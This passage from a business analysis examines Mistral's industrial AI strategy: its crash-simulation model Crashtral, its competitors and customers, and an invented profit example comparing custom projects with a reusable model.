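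Mistral depends in a small way on one of these competitors, Siemens. Siemens now owns Altair, which developed OpenRadioss, the open-source solver that produced Crashtral's training data. ActuIA also lists Siemens among Mistral's partners and clients.

Nvidia is Mistral's supplier, shareholder and competitor. It publishes PhysicsNeMo, a free toolkit for building physics models. A carmaker with enough specialists could use the toolkit to train a surrogate itself instead of paying Mistral. Nvidia makes its money from the processors that run the models, and it sells those either way, so it doesn't need to win the customer from Mistral.

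Among the start-ups, Britain's PhysicsX, America's Luminary and Switzerland's Neural Concept concentrate on engineering. They can give a customer their full attention, while Mistral is also building office assistants, data centres and general language models. VentureBeat asked whether these projects would fit together or leave the company with too few resources for each. Berthelot and Mackenzie also mention the start-ups of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief scientist, and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. Both companies are building "world models", which predict how people and objects move, and are more likely to compete for robotics work than for crash simulation.

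The large American laboratories have so far focused mainly on industrial uses other than simulating parts. In 2026 Google announced a partnership with Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots. The Next Web called the partnership the closest American equivalent to Mistral's offer. Anthropic's agreement with Hitachi puts Claude models into Hitachi's internal processes. But a laboratory with a much stronger language model than Mistral's could connect it to someone else's surrogates, and the language model may matter more than the surrogates for agents that operate engineering tools.

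Airbus, BMW and EDF are Mistral's customers, but they also compete with it through substantial AI programmes of their own. The Next Web asked whether Mistral would replace any of that work or only run pilots alongside it. Open weights make it easier for customers to do without Mistral. Once Crashtral is available to download, BMW's staff could fine-tune it themselves or hire a consultancy to do so, if the licence allows it. Mistral would then earn nothing from BMW's use of the model, despite having paid for the 40,000 simulations that trained it.

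### When custom work becomes a product

A supplier that builds something different for each large customer has to hire almost as fast as it sells. Mistral gained a little over 30 specialists when it bought Emmi AI, or about three for each of its ten industrial partners if divided evenly. It can hire more, but such specialists are scarce and expensive, and a new engineer needs time to learn how a carmaker tests its cars.

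A reusable model can leave Mistral with more money from each customer than a custom project, before the cost of the model itself. In an invented example, a custom project brings in €3 million a year and needs ten engineers at €200,000 each, leaving €1 million. With a reusable model, Mistral charges €2.5 million but needs three engineers, leaving €1.9 million per customer. It also has to spend €10 million a year on the shared model, however many customers it has.

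| Customers | Profit from custom projects | Profit with a reusable model | Engineers needed (custom / reusable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €5 million | −€0.5 million | 50 / 15 |
| 10 | €10 million | €9 million | 100 / 30 |
| 20 | €20 million | €28 million | 200 / 60 |
| 40 | €40 million | €66 million | 400 / 120 |

Custom work is safer while there are few customers. In this example, the reusable model becomes more profitable at 12 customers, and the difference in profit keeps growing after that.

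Crashtral is Mistral's clearest attempt to get there. Because it was trained on eight vehicles, it needs fewer than half as many simulations of an unfamiliar truck as a model trained from scratch. After the release in January, Mistral plans to charge for fine-tuning it through Forge, and customers would keep control of their data.

That promise also limits how much Mistral can reuse across customers. A model improves when it is trained on more kinds of vehicle, and the most valuable crash data is in carmakers' private archives. BMW is unlikely to let Mistral use a model trained on BMW's crash data for Stellantis, so each customer's improvements will probably stay with that customer. Mistral can reuse its methods, software and public training data, but it may have to repeat some work for every carmaker.

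Mistral can also leave more of the installation to partners. Accenture, the consultancy, signed a multi-year collaboration with Mistral in February 2026, and Sopra Steria and Computacenter do similar work under the Caisse des Dépôts contract. Mistral then needs fewer engineers but gives up part of the revenue, and the partner gets to know the customer better than Mistral does. This is less practical for crash models, because few consultants know how to train them.

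Palantir shows how long the change can take. It spent years sending engineers to customers before its software needed less adapting, and made its first full-year profit in 2023, twenty years after its founding. Mistral's investors may have to be patient too, particularly as the company is also paying for data centres.
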